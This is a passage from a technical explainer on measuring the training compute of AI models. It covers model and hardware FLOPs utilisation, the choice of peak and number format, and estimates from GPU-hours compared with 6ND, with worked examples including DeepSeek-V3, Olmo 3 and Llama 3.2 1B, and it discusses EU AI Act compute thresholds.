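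The figures from Tao and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues exclude recomputation, so the 2021 figure to compare them with is about 122 teraFLOP/s, not 163.

The 2021 formula does not fit these models, because each token passes through only some of their parameters. Training software therefore includes its own FLOP estimators, which do not all follow the same rules. Fan and colleagues compare their software with TorchTitan, another training framework, in tokens per second because the two programs count attention operations differently.

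Tokens per second and FLOP per second can also change by different amounts. Fan and colleagues increased the sequence length from about 8,000 to a million tokens on 512 GPUs, keeping the number of tokens per step the same. The step time rose from 5.1 to 35.8 seconds, so the GPUs processed tokens at a seventh of the earlier speed. Their throughput in FLOP/s fell by only 30%, from 1,258 to 883 teraFLOP/s, because attention takes many more operations per token in longer sequences.

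### Estimating the length of a run

Narayanan and colleagues also use throughput to estimate how long training will take. For a model with P parameters and T training tokens:

1. Each step processes Bs tokens, so the run has T ÷ Bs steps.
2. Each step takes F ÷ nX seconds.
3. If the two small fractions are left out, F is about 96Bslh². P is about 12lh², so F is about 8BsP.
4. Multiplying the number of steps by the time per step gives:

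Training time ≈ 8TP ÷ nX

Megatron-Turing NLG 530B was trained on 270 billion tokens. With 2,240 GPUs each delivering 126 teraFLOP/s, the estimated training time is 8 × 270 billion × 530 billion ÷ (2,240 × 126 × 10¹²), which is about 4.06 million seconds, or 47 days.

The factor of 8 is correct only if the throughput X includes recomputation. Most recent throughput figures exclude it, and for those the factor should be 6. Using 8 instead makes the estimated training time a third too long.

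### What the step time leaves out

The 47-day figure assumes that every step is as fast as the measured ones and that nothing interrupts the run. Measurements often cover only a few steps. *AxoNN* (2021), which describes another training framework, uses the formula from Narayanan and colleagues with a step time averaged over ten batches. Fan and colleagues average over ten steps at a time and report the median of those averages, so a few very slow intervals would hardly affect the result.

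Even without failures, some parts of a run differ from a normal step. Smith and colleagues began with batches of 32 sequences and reached 1,920 only after 12 billion tokens, and the smaller batches kept their 35-stage pipeline less busy. They also paused training to measure the loss on text they had set aside. Each measurement took four forward passes over a full batch, which is about as much arithmetic as one training step with recomputation.

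Failures usually take up more time. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of the training run. After a crash, it loads the latest checkpoint and repeats any steps completed since then. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training times, splits the total duration into effective training, initialisation, recovery from faults and saving checkpoints. The effective training time ratio is the effective training time divided by the total duration.

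*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects figures from Meta and ByteDance. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training. ByteDance spent 97% of the time on effective training over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

The AI company Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Only 77% of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and the run had to recover 103 times.

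The first new step typically came 9.7 minutes after a failure, but the GPUs then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. The 77% includes these slow steps as productive time, so the slowdown shows up only in the average speed. In steady operation, the GPUs ran at 21% of their 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, or about 470 teraFLOP/s. The average over all executed steps was 18% of peak. Multiplying that average by the 77% gives roughly 310 teraFLOP/s over the whole 21.9 days, about two thirds of the steady speed.

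*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU for the 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the 5.5 trillion tokens of the main training stage would take about 32,500 GPU-days. The stage actually took about 40,700 GPU-days (9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024), which is 25% more. The developers attribute the slower pace to crashes and other engineering problems.

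Evaluation took up a larger share of the later stages. To fine-tune the model on example answers, the Olmo team trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results.

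## Why do reported utilisation figures disagree?

Developers count different operations when they calculate a run's throughput, and they divide it by different peaks, so one run can have several correct utilisation figures. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 and calculated that it ran at 44% of peak. The figure falls to 34% if attention operations are not counted. It is 22% if they are counted but the throughput is divided by the peak that NVIDIA lists for sparse matrices, which is twice as high.

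### MFU and HFU

Google introduced model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The calculation starts with the number of tokens per second that the chips could process if they always ran at peak speed. Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, quote the formula:

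R = P ÷ (6N + 12LHQT)

- R is the maximum number of tokens per second.
- P is the peak throughput of all the chips together, in FLOP/s.
- N is the number of parameters.
- L is the number of layers.
- H is the number of attention heads in each layer and Q is the size of each head. H × Q equals the model's width.
- T is the number of tokens in each sequence.

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the measured number of tokens per second divided by R, the number of tokens per second the hardware could process at its peak FLOP rate. R is that peak rate divided by the training compute per token, which includes 6 FLOP per parameter and the full count for attention.

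Meta reported training its first 65-billion-parameter Llama model at about 380 tokens per second per A100. An A100 running at its peak of 312 teraFLOP/s could process 768 tokens per second when training that model, so the training run's model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was 49%.

Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) uses the same peak as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) but counts every operation the chips execute, including activation recomputation. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, HFU is about a third higher than MFU. According to Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*, a higher MFU directly means faster training because MFU leaves out recomputation. Repeating more operations, however, can raise HFU even if training gets slower.

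*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports an HFU of 57.8% for PaLM's training run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Google gives an MFU of 46% for the run. If the software had repeated the whole forward pass, the HFU would be about 1.33 times the MFU. The actual ratio is about 1.26, which suggests that the software repeated most of the forward pass but not all of it.

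Google compares PaLM's MFU of 46% with 21% for GPT-3 and 30% for Megatron-Turing NLG, but warns that PaLM's design differs from theirs. PaLM runs the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer in parallel, which helps the chips work faster. A higher MFU can therefore come from the model's design as well as from better chips or software.

### Converting a published speed to MFU

The Megatron-LM benchmarks by Narayanan and colleagues include a model with 18.4 billion parameters, which ran at 135 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 256 A100s. That is 43% of the peak, but the 135 teraFLOP/s includes recomputation, so the 43% is an HFU. Hagemann and colleagues convert it to an MFU of 34%:

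| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 1,024 sequences × 2,048 tokens | 2.10 million |
| Step time | 8 × 2.10 million × 18.4 billion ÷ (256 × 135 × 10¹²) | 8.93 s |
| Tokens per second | 2.10 million ÷ 8.93 s | 235,000 |
| Training compute per token | 6 × 18.4 billion + 12 × 40 layers × 6,144 × 2,048 | 116 billion FLOP |
| Maximum tokens per second, R | 256 × 312 × 10¹² ÷ 116 billion | 686,000 |
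| MFU | 235,000 ÷ 686,000 | 34% |

Google converts the same benchmarks by multiplying the published utilisation by 0.75, which gives 32.5% for this model. The two results differ because the step time in the table is estimated at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out attention, while the compute per token includes it. The estimated step time is therefore too short. With the full Megatron-LM formula, the step takes about 9.4 seconds and the MFU is 32.5%, so Google's shortcut is more accurate here.

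For Megatron-Turing NLG, the published 126 teraFLOP/s corresponds to an HFU of 40% and an MFU of 30%.

A run without activation recomputation can still have an HFU slightly above its MFU, because most developers use FlashAttention. This program speeds up attention and saves memory by repeating part of the attention step during the backward pass. Hagemann and colleagues reached their highest MFU, 70.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model, with FlashAttention and no other recomputation.

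### Attention, embeddings and padding

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published MFU figures for its DeepSeek-V3 model using both counts of attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 43.7% with the full count and 38.9% with the causal count, for the same speed on 2,048 H800 GPUs (modified H100s). The difference is half of the attention operations, so leaving out attention entirely would give about 34%. According to the paper, the full count follows Megatron-LM and the causal count follows FlashAttention.

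The choice has a similar effect on Hu's BF16 run, which processed 18,812 tokens per second on each GB200 GPU. All the utilisation figures in the table below use a peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s as the denominator.

| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters without the input table, no attention | 45.0 billion | 33.9% |
| Parameters without the input table, causal attention | 51.5 billion | 38.7% |
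| Parameters without the input table, full attention (Hu's method) | 57.9 billion | 43.6% |
| All parameters, full attention | 61.1 billion | 46.0% |

The last row uses the PaLM formula but counts every parameter in N, including the input embedding table. This makes a bigger difference for models with large vocabularies. Hagemann and colleagues caution that their 128,000-token vocabulary can make their MFU look better than that of models with smaller vocabularies.

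The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves attention out and counts 6 FLOP for each active parameter, including the output layer but not the input table. Omitting attention makes little difference to the count for the main training stage, where it took about 2% of the operations. Beam's training sequences contain several documents, and each token can use only the earlier tokens in its own document, so even a causal count of attention over the whole sequence would be too high.

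The omission could matter more in the later stages, which trained the model on longer sequences. Reflection reports a median MFU of 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of the drop may come from the calculation, which counts none of the extra attention operations. Fan and colleagues tested sequences of up to a million tokens and reported a 30% fall in throughput, which would have been 86% if they had left attention operations out of the count.

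Some tokens are padding, added to fill out sequences that are too short. Tao and colleagues count only tokens that contribute to the loss, which excludes padding. A developer who includes padding will report higher utilisation, although the model learns nothing from the extra tokens.

### Dense and sparse peaks

NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, or 5,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU. This assumes the 2:4 sparsity pattern, whose extra speed ordinary training cannot use, so Hu halves the figure to get the dense peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s. Dividing by 5,000 instead would halve the utilisation of his BF16 run to 21.8%.

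Developers of mixture-of-experts models should also use the dense peak, because choosing a few experts for each token doesn't put zeros into the experts' matrices. Tao and colleagues make this point about their own models and divide by 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the dense BF16 peak of a B300. Reflection uses the same peak for Beam.

Even the dense peak is higher than a GPU can sustain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 teraFLOP/s for its training runs on H100s. That is 56% utilisation if measured against NVIDIA's dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, but 70% if measured against 794.5 teraFLOP/s, an estimate of the highest speed that matrix products can reach in practice.

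One reason for the gap is clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) states that the H100's peak of 989 teraFLOP/s assumes its matrix units run at 1,830 MHz. The team at NVIDIA measured an average of 1,352 MHz during a long series of large matrix multiplications, because the GPU slows down to limit its power and temperature. At that clock speed, an H100 can perform at most 731 teraFLOP/s.

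### The number format of the peak

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly in FP8, but both of its MFU figures use the BF16 peak. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so using it would halve the figures to 21.9% and 19.5%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), which uses MFU to predict GPU power draw, instead defines the peak according to the format used in the run.

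A change of number format can therefore make a run faster while its MFU rises or falls, depending on which peak is used. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 at 857 teraFLOP/s per GB200 in BF16 and 1,048 in an 8-bit format, with somewhat different settings. Utilisation rises from 34% to 42% if both runs are measured against the BF16 peak, but falls from 34% to 21% if each is measured against its own format's peak.

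Tao and colleagues use the BF16 peak for all their runs, including those in 8-bit formats, so the percentages are proportional to speed. They label the figures accordingly and explain that the percentages do not measure how much of the FP8 peak each run used. Hu does the same for FP4 training and calls the result BF16 MFU. His fastest FP4 run processed 37,877 tokens per second per GPU, about twice as many as the BF16 run, and had a BF16 MFU of 87.7%. This measure can exceed 100% because FP4 arithmetic can run four times as fast as BF16 on these GPUs.

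The FP4 peak isn't a good choice for this run either, since Hu used FP4 only for the matrix products with the layers' parameters. Attention and the output layer stayed in BF16. Pedersen and colleagues give a formula for the effective peak of a run with several formats:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

F₁ is the number of operations in the first format and P₁ is that format's peak, and likewise for the other formats. The sum in brackets is the time the operations would take if each ran at the peak for its format. Of the 57.9 billion FLOP per token in Hu's run, about 41.9 billion were in FP4 and 16.0 billion in BF16, so the effective peak is about 5,460 teraFLOP/s.

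| Peak used for Hu's fastest FP4 run | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 2,500 | 88% |
| Effective peak | 5,460 | 40% |
| FP4 peak | 10,000 | 22% |

The BF16 run reached 44% utilisation. The FP4 run was twice as fast but used a slightly smaller share of the peak speed available in its number formats, known as the effective peak. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) calculated against the BF16 peak is useful for comparing training speeds, while comparing a run with its effective peak shows how much faster the same calculation could run.

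MFU calculated against an effective peak can also change when throughput does not. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200s that normally mixed BF16, FP8 and FP4. When the developers switched to BF16 alone to look for faults, throughput in FLOP/s stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the effective peak was lower.

### Steady speed and whole-run averages

Most benchmarks measure utilisation during steady operation. Hagemann and colleagues time ten steps and discard the first, and Hu takes the median of steps 40 to 100.

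Beam's MFU was 21% in steady operation, 18% over all executed steps, and about 14% over the whole run, including unproductive time. The 21% is the right figure to compare with a benchmark, while the 14% is more appropriate for calculating how much training was done per GPU-hour.

An average across a company's GPUs can also differ from the results of its best-known runs. Pedersen and colleagues describe a review of several large GPU clusters at NVIDIA, which found an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks. They consider an MFU of 35–50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU.

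### Errors in the operation count

MFU is only as accurate as the formula used to count the model's operations, and training software may apply a formula that doesn't fit a new design. Pedersen and colleagues compared reported MFU with measurements from the GPUs' own counters for 608 training jobs on H100s. The counters record the share of time the matrix units are active, which the team adjusted for clock speed. They found two errors in versions of Megatron-LM that affected 82 of the jobs.

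The training software reported a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 54% for a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 288 GPUs, while the counters showed 26%. The model shortened each token's vector from 2,048 values to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software used the original length and so overcounted the experts' operations. The corrected MFU was 18%.

The counters include recomputation, so they measure something closer to HFU. If this job repeated its whole forward pass, an MFU of 18% would correspond to an HFU of about 25%, which would explain most of the remaining difference. The counters also include operations on the zeros that the GPU adds when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the blocks it processes. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, the team measured an average of 2–3% more operations than the theoretical number.

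The other error affected a model that combined several types of layer. The software treated every layer as an attention block followed by a dense feed-forward block, and reported an MFU of 24.5% where the counters showed 15.6%. After the developers corrected the formula, the software reported about 18% for a similar model, within one percentage point of the counters.

### A fixed calculation for benchmarks

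CCL-Bench, a benchmark from Cornell University, applies one set of rules to all submissions. Contributors upload a detailed timing record of at least five training steps, made after five warm-up steps, with a description of the model, hardware and software. As Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, explain, the benchmark's software then calculates MFU itself. For training on GPUs, the operations per token are:

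6 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

The software calculates utilisation by multiplying the FLOPs per token by the number of tokens per step, then dividing by the step time, the number of GPUs and the BF16 peak of one GPU. This method settles most of the choices above, since it counts full attention, excludes recomputation and uses the BF16 peak for every number format.

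If a contributor leaves out the number of active parameters, the software uses the total number instead. For a model like Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters out of 501.3 billion, this would make the parameter term about 21 times too large.

The TPU calculation also divides the operation count from the timing record by the time the chips spent on those operations, whereas the GPU calculation divides by the time for the whole step. If a chip computes at 60% of its peak for half of each step and waits for data during the other half, the TPU method gives an MFU of 60% and the GPU method gives 30%. Comparisons between GPUs and TPUs should therefore use step times or tokens per second for the same model.

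### What a comparable report must state

The most useful figure to publish with an MFU is the measured tokens per second per GPU, because readers can use it to recalculate the MFU with their own operation count and peak. The table lists the other information they need, with values from Hu's BF16 run as an example. A report on a complete training run should also give the average over all steps and the share of total time taken by productive steps. If some tokens were padding, the report should state whether the speed includes them.

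| Item | Hu's BF16 run |
|---|---|
| Measured speed | 18,812 tokens per second per GPU |
| Hardware | 32 GB200 GPUs |
| Number format of the run | BF16 |
| Parameters counted | 7.50 billion (all except the input table) |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens |
| Attention | Full count |
| Recomputation | Used for every eighth layer, but not counted |
| Peak throughput | 2,500 teraFLOP/s per GPU, dense BF16 |
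| Period measured | Median of steps 40 to 100 |
| Resulting MFU | 43.6% |

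## How is training compute estimated from GPU-hours, and do the two methods agree?

Utilisation also lets a reader work backwards, from the time a run occupied its GPUs to the number of operations they performed:

C = chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation

The time is in seconds and the peak in FLOP/s per chip. This hardware-based estimate requires no information about the model or its training data, so outsiders use it when a developer has published little more than the GPU type and the length of the run. If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission's guidelines apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

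### A worked example: iGPT-L

In 2020 OpenAI announced that it had trained iGPT-L, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is the GPU that preceded NVIDIA's A100. Epoch AI estimates the training compute as follows:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 2,500 days × 86,400 s | OpenAI |
| Peak throughput | 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s | NVIDIA's datasheet, 16-bit format |
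| Utilisation | 30% | Assumption |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | Product of the three |

OpenAI did not state which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because large companies have engineers who can use the faster formats. It assumed 30% utilisation, the lower end of its usual 30–40% range, because the V100 comes close to 125 teraFLOP/s only if the model's matrices have suitable dimensions. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

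### Choosing the peak and the utilisation

When a developer gives no utilisation figure, Epoch AI's guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Its newer documentation describes 30–50% as typical of large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. The evidence behind these defaults is mixed. For example, the guide cites the 43–52% that Narayanan and colleagues achieved in 2021, which would be about 32–39% if recomputation were not counted.

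For Olmo 3, the two methods agree to within about 2% at the default 30% utilization. The main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 40,700 H100-days, which gives 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% of the BF16 peak. 6ND gives 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the stage's 5.5 trillion tokens. Assuming 50% utilization would have raised the GPU-hour estimate to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI notes that these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. If a paper doesn't name the GPU, the guide suggests using the average peak of the GPUs in other papers from that year. For 2021, that is 64.7 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit formats and 366 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats,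 so the choice of format changes the result by a factor of 5.7.

The utilisation must also be averaged over the same period as the GPU time. For Reflection's Beam model, the whole run's GPU time gives 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the steady utilisation of 21%, but 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the whole-run average of about 14%.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and reports about 2.66 million H800-hours for pretraining, the main training stage. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

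*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports a throughput of 385 teraFLOP/s per GPU with the causal count of attention and 432 teraFLOP/s with the full count. Multiplying these by the GPU time gives hardware-based estimates of 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% and 26% above the 6ND result.

Attention explains nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek puts the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, while the parameters alone account for 222 billion. The two methods agree closely if both treat attention the same way. In the table below, the 278 billion and the 338 teraFLOP/s are extrapolated from DeepSeek's figures.

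| Attention | FLOP per token | Times 14.8 trillion tokens | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Times 2.66 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 338 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Causal count | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 385 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Full count | 278 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 432 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

However, the two calculations are not independent, because both use the figure of 250 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs, or 1,542 tokens per second per GPU. Multiplying that by 250 billion FLOP per token gives the 385 teraFLOP/s. If the 250 billion were wrong, both results would be wrong by the same proportion. The same applies to any hardware-based estimate that uses the developer's own MFU, because the developer needs an operation count to calculate MFU.

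The comparison tests whether the token count, training speed and GPU-hours are consistent. At 272.8 billion tokens per day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the reported figure. This leaves almost no time for crashes or slow steps, whereas the Olmo 3 run took 25% longer than its training speed implied. Either DeepSeek had very few interruptions, or it calculated the GPU-hours from the speed instead of logging them.

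### Pairing the FP8 peak with a BF16 utilisation

An outsider who doesn't know the throughput has to choose a peak rate and assume a utilisation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, so the FP8 peak may seem the obvious choice. NVIDIA advertises an FP8 peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s for the H100, according to Colfax Research, which publishes guides to GPU programming. That is twice the BF16 peak, and the H800's matrix units are as fast as the H100's in FP8.

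The usual utilisation rates come mostly from 16-bit runs, though, and developers calculated them with 16-bit peaks. Using such a rate with the FP8 peak doubles the estimate:

| Peak per GPU | Utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 989 teraFLOP/s | 40%, assumed | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| FP8, 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 40%, assumed | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| FP8, 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 19.5%, from DeepSeek's throughput | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

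DeepSeek's GPUs didn't reach 40% of the FP8 peak because they spent part of their time on BF16 operations, communication and waiting. Switching the matrix products to FP8 doesn't speed up any of these.

*Artemium's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, includes an example of this mistake, an estimate for DeepSeek-V3 that combines an FP8 peak of 1,400 teraFLOP/s with an assumed utilisation of 40%. Using the thread's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours, this comes to 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 times the 6ND result.

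Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* instead calculates utilisation from training compute. From about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an FP8 peak of 1,500 teraFLOP/s, it finds a utilisation of around 23%. That peak is for the PCIe version of the H800, which is slower than the SXM version DeepSeek says it used. With the SXM version's peak, utilisation would be about 17%.

The error could move a model across a legal threshold. With the FP8 peak, any assumed utilisation above 53% would put DeepSeek-V3 over 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for presumed systemic risk in general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Erben and colleagues include values up to 60% in their typical range.

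In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the chips' peak theoretical performance but does not specify a number format. Erben and colleagues recommend the peak for the format used in training. For GPUs that run several jobs in different formats at once, they recommend the peak for the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total. Either choice gives the right result if utilisation is calculated relative to the same peak.

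### A comparison of 23 models

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression between them had an R² of 0.897. In an earlier comparison of a few models, Epoch AI found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

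R² measures how closely the points follow the regression line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It does not measure whether the two estimates are equal, and would be 1 even if the hardware-based estimate were always exactly three times the other. A high R² is also easier to reach when the models vary widely in size, because a twofold disagreement is then small compared with the differences between models.

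The average of 1.4 is more informative, but some of the disagreements are much larger. Erben and colleagues appear to divide the larger estimate by the smaller one, so no ratio can be below 1. If so, an average of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 means that at least one of the 23 models has a ratio of about 2.5 or more. Elsewhere in the study, they cite Epoch AI's earlier work for the claim that the methods differ by no more than a factor of two.

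The sample includes only unusually well-documented models, for which an estimator knows the GPU and the training time and often has a good idea of the utilisation. The 1.4 therefore indicates how far careful estimates differ when most inputs are public. The error could be much larger for a model whose developer disclosed only a few. If some utilisation figures came from the developers' own operation counts, as with DeepSeek-V3, the two methods agree partly because both rely on operation counts.

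Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower than the geometric mean whenever the estimates differ. If the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each. The true value may be further away, since it need not lie between the estimates. Averaging can also make a good estimate worse. For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean of the 6ND result and the mistaken estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50% above the 6ND result.

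Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because utilisation is hard to guess. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware-based method for regulation, since it works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design. The method's main disadvantage is that GPU-hours alone do not show which operations the chips performed.

### Model H in the Commission's annex

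The annex to the Commission's guidelines estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with around a billion parameters, to justify the threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. It uses 6ND for six of them and the hardware-based method for the other two. One of those two, a language model with 1 billion parameters called Model H, took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s with 80 GB of memory, according to its model card. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the highest figure in the list.

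These details match Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 1B*, which lists 370,000 GPU-hours for the 1B model, and Meta names the same hardware. According to NVIDIA's copy of the card, Meta trained the Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion tokens. That figure and the model's 1.23 billion parameters make an architecture-based estimate possible.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based | 370,000 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 50% | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
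| 6ND, rounded size | 6 × 1 billion × 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6ND, exact size | 6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10²² FLOP |

The hardware-based result is ten times the 6ND result for the exact size, and the gap would be wider if this model was trained on fewer than 9 trillion tokens. The two methods would agree if the GPUs had run at 5% of their peak instead of 50%. Either utilisation was far lower than the Commission assumed, or the 370,000 hours include a lot of work that 6ND doesn't count.

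Meta's training method makes the second explanation possible. The company first pruned a larger model by removing some of its parameters. It then trained the smaller model to reproduce the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (the scores those models give each possible next token). Calculating these logits requires forward passes through much larger models, and 6ND for the small model excludes that compute.

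But Meta lists this work separately. NVIDIA's copy lists 830,000 GPU-hours for training the 1B and 3B models and another 86,000 for generating logits. The 86,000 hours may not cover all of the logit generation. Running the 70B model over 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what H100s could do in 86,000 GPU-hours at peak FP8 speed. Meta must have used the 70B model on only some of the tokens or counted part of the work elsewhere, possibly as training time.

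Attention on long sequences would also add operations that 6ND omits, especially in such a small model. The card gives neither the throughput nor a breakdown of the 370,000 hours, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much each factor contributed.

The choice of method decides whether Model H exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, since the 6ND result is 6.6 × 10²² and the Commission's figure is 6.6 × 10²³. This tenfold gap is far larger than the 30% error that the guidelines allow. However, it has little effect on the case for the threshold. Using the 6ND result moves Model H from the top of the list to the bottom but lowers the median of the eight models only from about 1.55 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

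The other hardware-based example, Model B, generates images and took 200,000 A100-hours to train. The Commission again assumes 50% utilization and gets 10²³ FLOP. With Epoch AI's default of 40% for models of this kind, the result would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold.

### Models whose developers disclose little

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its GPU time, Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever evidence it can find, such as remarks about cost, second-hand reports and comparisons with earlier models.

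Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Its stated range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, about a factor of three in each direction. Converting a cost into FLOP requires a price per GPU-hour as well as the hardware's peak throughput and utilisation.

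Epoch AI can also estimate compute from a model's test results, as its documentation explains:

1. It collects the scores of many models with known training compute on a range of benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the compute.
3. It reads the curves in reverse to find how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's scores.
4. It checks the method by leaving out some benchmark results, and combines the estimate with any information about the developer's computing resources.

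Estimating compute from benchmark scores works only if the undisclosed model uses its compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but performs significantly worse. A curve fitted to the Llama 3 models would therefore estimate DeepSeek-V3's compute at more than double the actual amount. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by using models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

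Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by how certain they are. Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | Known hardware and training time, utilisation assumed to be 30–50% |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | MedBERT, because of the unknown number format |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | GPT-4, from second-hand reports about its hardware and training time |

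Each model has a single confidence label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. The compute estimate may therefore be more certain than the label indicates.

The two methods agree less well for Llama 3.2 1B. Its GPU-hours and a utilisation of 30% give 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's rules would class that estimate as "Confident", with an interval from 1.3 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴. The 6ND result, 6.6 × 10²², is below that interval.

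Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a larger Anthropic model, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on the likely compute of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It labels the estimate speculative but considers 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP probable. Allowing for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction would give a much wider range, from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower end is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the upper end is about nine times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

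## Which computation counts as training?

Both methods of estimating training compute require deciding which work to count. After pretraining, a developer may fine-tune a model on example answers and train it further with reinforcement learning. Other models may have written some of the training text, and the developer has usually run unsuccessful experiments as well. Everyone counts pretraining, but published standards differ on much of the rest.

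### Four standards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief from May 2024, is the earliest of the four standards compared here. The Forum is an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers. It wrote the brief because governments had begun to attach safety measures to compute thresholds without saying how to measure compute.

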